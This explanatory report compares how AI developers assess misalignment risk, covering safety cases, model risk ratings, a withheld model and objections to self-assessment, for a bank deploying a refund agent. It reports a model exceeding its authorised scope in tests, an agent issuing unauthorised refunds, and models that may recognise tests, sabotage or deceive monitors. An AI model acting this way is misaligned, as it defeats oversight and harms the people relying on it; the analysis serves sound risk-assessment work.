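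| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025; new procedures described in November 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Own category for misalignment? | Yes | No | Shared with machine-learning research |
| Threshold | Heavy reliance, sensitive access and capacity for subterfuge | Cyber capability, under version 2 | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness; critical levels for research ability |
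| Evidence | A report every three to six months on capabilities, propensities and safeguards | Safety cases and evidence of aligned behaviour | A safety case for critical capabilities, under a 2025 rule |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety review, which an advisory group and a board committee may oversee | A corporate governance body |
| What follows | A published argument, and a delay in limited cases | No move to the next stage without a review | No general release without approval |

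All three companies describe misalignment mainly in terms of what a model could do and what it has access to, whereas the bank starts from what the agent has done. The companies' approach suits a harm that must not happen even once.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The bank could write one for its limit on single losses, with the main claim that a faulty update will cost less than £50,000. That claim depends on three smaller ones: that the payment system holds every refund for a day, that the daily tests catch a version that gets every refund wrong, and that the duty manager can freeze the held payments as soon as a test fails.

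The bank can check each claim separately. If the tests missed the fault until the end of the third day, the bank would lose £80,000 even though the hold had worked perfectly. A reviewer can see from the case that the conclusion depends on the tests, which would not be obvious from a list of controls.

Developers have also begun to use safety cases for whole models. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February 2025 that it would put a model with critical capabilities on general release only if a governance body approved its safety case, and that it would keep reviewing the case afterwards. OpenAI lists safety cases among its new processes. Anthropic's risk reports have much the same structure, but their main claim is about a model's use across the world and inside the company, rather than in a single organization such as a bank.

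### The ratings of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

In its system cards, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. It released both models. The ratings are given in words, not numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate rose by half or tenfold.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company argues for an assessment of this kind. The main argument concerns Mythos 5 and an unnamed model. The report predates Opus 5.5, so it can't explain that model's higher rating. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing harm unnoticed. It then separates known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed, and judges the expected harm from the known kind to be low.

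Within unknown misalignment, Anthropic distinguishes models that are misaligned in every context from those that misbehave only in some. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" because of its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if misalignment were pervasive and unknown, but expects them to do so in most other cases.

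The conclusion therefore depends heavily on pervasive misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic describes what each of its four reasons shows as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so it does not claim that any one of them is enough alone. Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if no single flaw could undermine them all. If models can recognise when someone is testing them, both the assessment of the new model and the good record of earlier models may be misleading.

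Anthropic's argument also became more detailed during 2026. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the equivalent chapter was titled "Sabotage" and relied on prior expectations and an alignment assessment, which found limited misalignment in particular contexts but no dangerous coherent goals. By August, Anthropic was arguing separately about how much harm its models' known misalignment could do. This part is more useful to deployers because they can test for known misalignment.

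### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In its November post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". OpenAI thus confirmed the delay and gave safety as the reason, but its explanation would fit many different test results.

The specific finding, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, which Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Journal also reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. The two accounts are compatible, but "shelved" suggests that OpenAI has given up on the release, while "more time" leaves it open.

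If the press account is right, the model, like the refund agent, went beyond what people had authorised. OpenAI didn't have to prove that the model had hostile aims before deciding to withhold it.

OpenAI held a model back while Anthropic released one with a higher risk rating, but the companies ran different tests, so these decisions do not show that OpenAI is stricter. Anthropic's threshold also concerns sabotage that could contribute to a global catastrophe, whereas a model that exceeds its scope may cause only financial losses. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

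### Objections to the developers' assessments

The people who judge a model's risk work for the company that wants to sell it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the decision depends largely on the argument that competitors' models create similar risks. Anthropic must obtain outside review only if the public report on a highly capable model leaves out important information or if the trust requests a review. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's update, similarly criticises the update for its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

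The Code deals with part of this problem. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or products. The bank followed the same principle when it let the risk team, not the head of customer operations, decide whether to restart the agent. The Code also requires independent evaluators to test models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

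Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing whole risk reports, and calls its own attempts an experiment. At least one outside group has assessed its risk report. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported in October that METR had questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This gives the rating some support, though an evaluator can agree with a conclusion without trusting the method to give the right answer in future.

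Amodei accepts much of the case against letting developers assess their own models. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. According to Mathur, Amodei wants mandatory outside testing, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and regulators who could block even the training or internal use of a model. His critics doubt that Anthropic's conduct matches this. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin objected that a bill Anthropic had drafted would make it very hard for the government to block a deployment, and that the company's separate legal compliance framework had no binding rules on internal use. In reply, Amodei pointed to costly decisions such as delaying Mythos and to the company's extensive reports. Those decisions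 show that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they don't address the objection about internal use, where the company itself, in its policy, expects the misalignment risk to arise first.

People also disagree about whether a company has crossed its own thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as a "High" risk for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with that rating should have safeguards against unpredictable or deceptive behavior in heavy internal use, and some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put them in place. OpenAI said little about how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, which the commentary on the framework had identified as a reason for such disputes. Its new safety reviews may help if it publishes the criteria for passing them.

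An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a full argument about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). So it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. This was sensible because it removed the temptation to settle a borderline case in the company's favour. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy, and it has since revised the wording of several thresholds. Even if each revision was an improvement, outsiders will find it hard to check a model against thresholds that keep changing.

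The most difficult objection is that present tests are weak evidence about future behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that a model commits a catastrophic act in fewer than one in ten million tasks, a developer would need about 30 million independent tests in which no such act occurred (by the rule of three). No developer can run that many realistic tests on each model, and even then the results would be unreliable if the model recognised the tests.

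A clean result is weaker evidence of alignment if the model often recognises that it is being assessed. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 5% chance of being severely misaligned, and that an assessment detects severe misalignment 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model often recognises the assessment, so that the detection rate falls to 30%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 3.6%, though the report would look the same to a reader.

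Anthropic acknowledges most of this. It lists as limitations of its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, have stronger covert abilities than it has found, or change suddenly as they grow. In response, Anthropic, like OpenAI, backs up its tests with containment and monitoring. But these layers are only partly independent, because a model that can deceive its testers may also be better at deceiving its monitors.

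### What a deployer can infer from a system card

The bank can use a system card to decide which faults to test for. For example, if a developer reports that its model finds ways around a policy when a customer is upset, the bank can write test disputes with upset customers. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is useful in the same way. In September 2026 the company published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with its process for investigating and disclosing such cases. The bank can write its own tests based on any reports that might apply to refunds. Reporting is voluntary and OpenAI chooses what to include, so its models may have faults it hasn't reported.

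The card can also show which version the developer tested, which tools and safeguards that version had, and how openly the developer discusses its doubts. The bank should check whether the safeguards come with the product it is buying, because a developer may closely monitor its own staff's use of a model but leave customers to arrange their own monitoring.

The bank can't read its own error rate from the card. The Code's safety chapter covers models, not the systems that other companies build with them, although developers should consider how others are likely to use a model. A model with a low rating for catastrophic misalignment could still issue thousands of forbidden refunds, since none of them would help cause a global catastrophe. The bank also can't use the ratings to rank suppliers, because each developer defines its own risks and decides what "low" means.

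If the bank's agent ran on Claude, the move from "very low" to "low" would be a good reason to ask Anthropic what had changed and to run the full set of tests before switching to Opus 5.5. The bank would have no grounds for changing the expected loss of £4,400 a month in its risk register until it had the test results.
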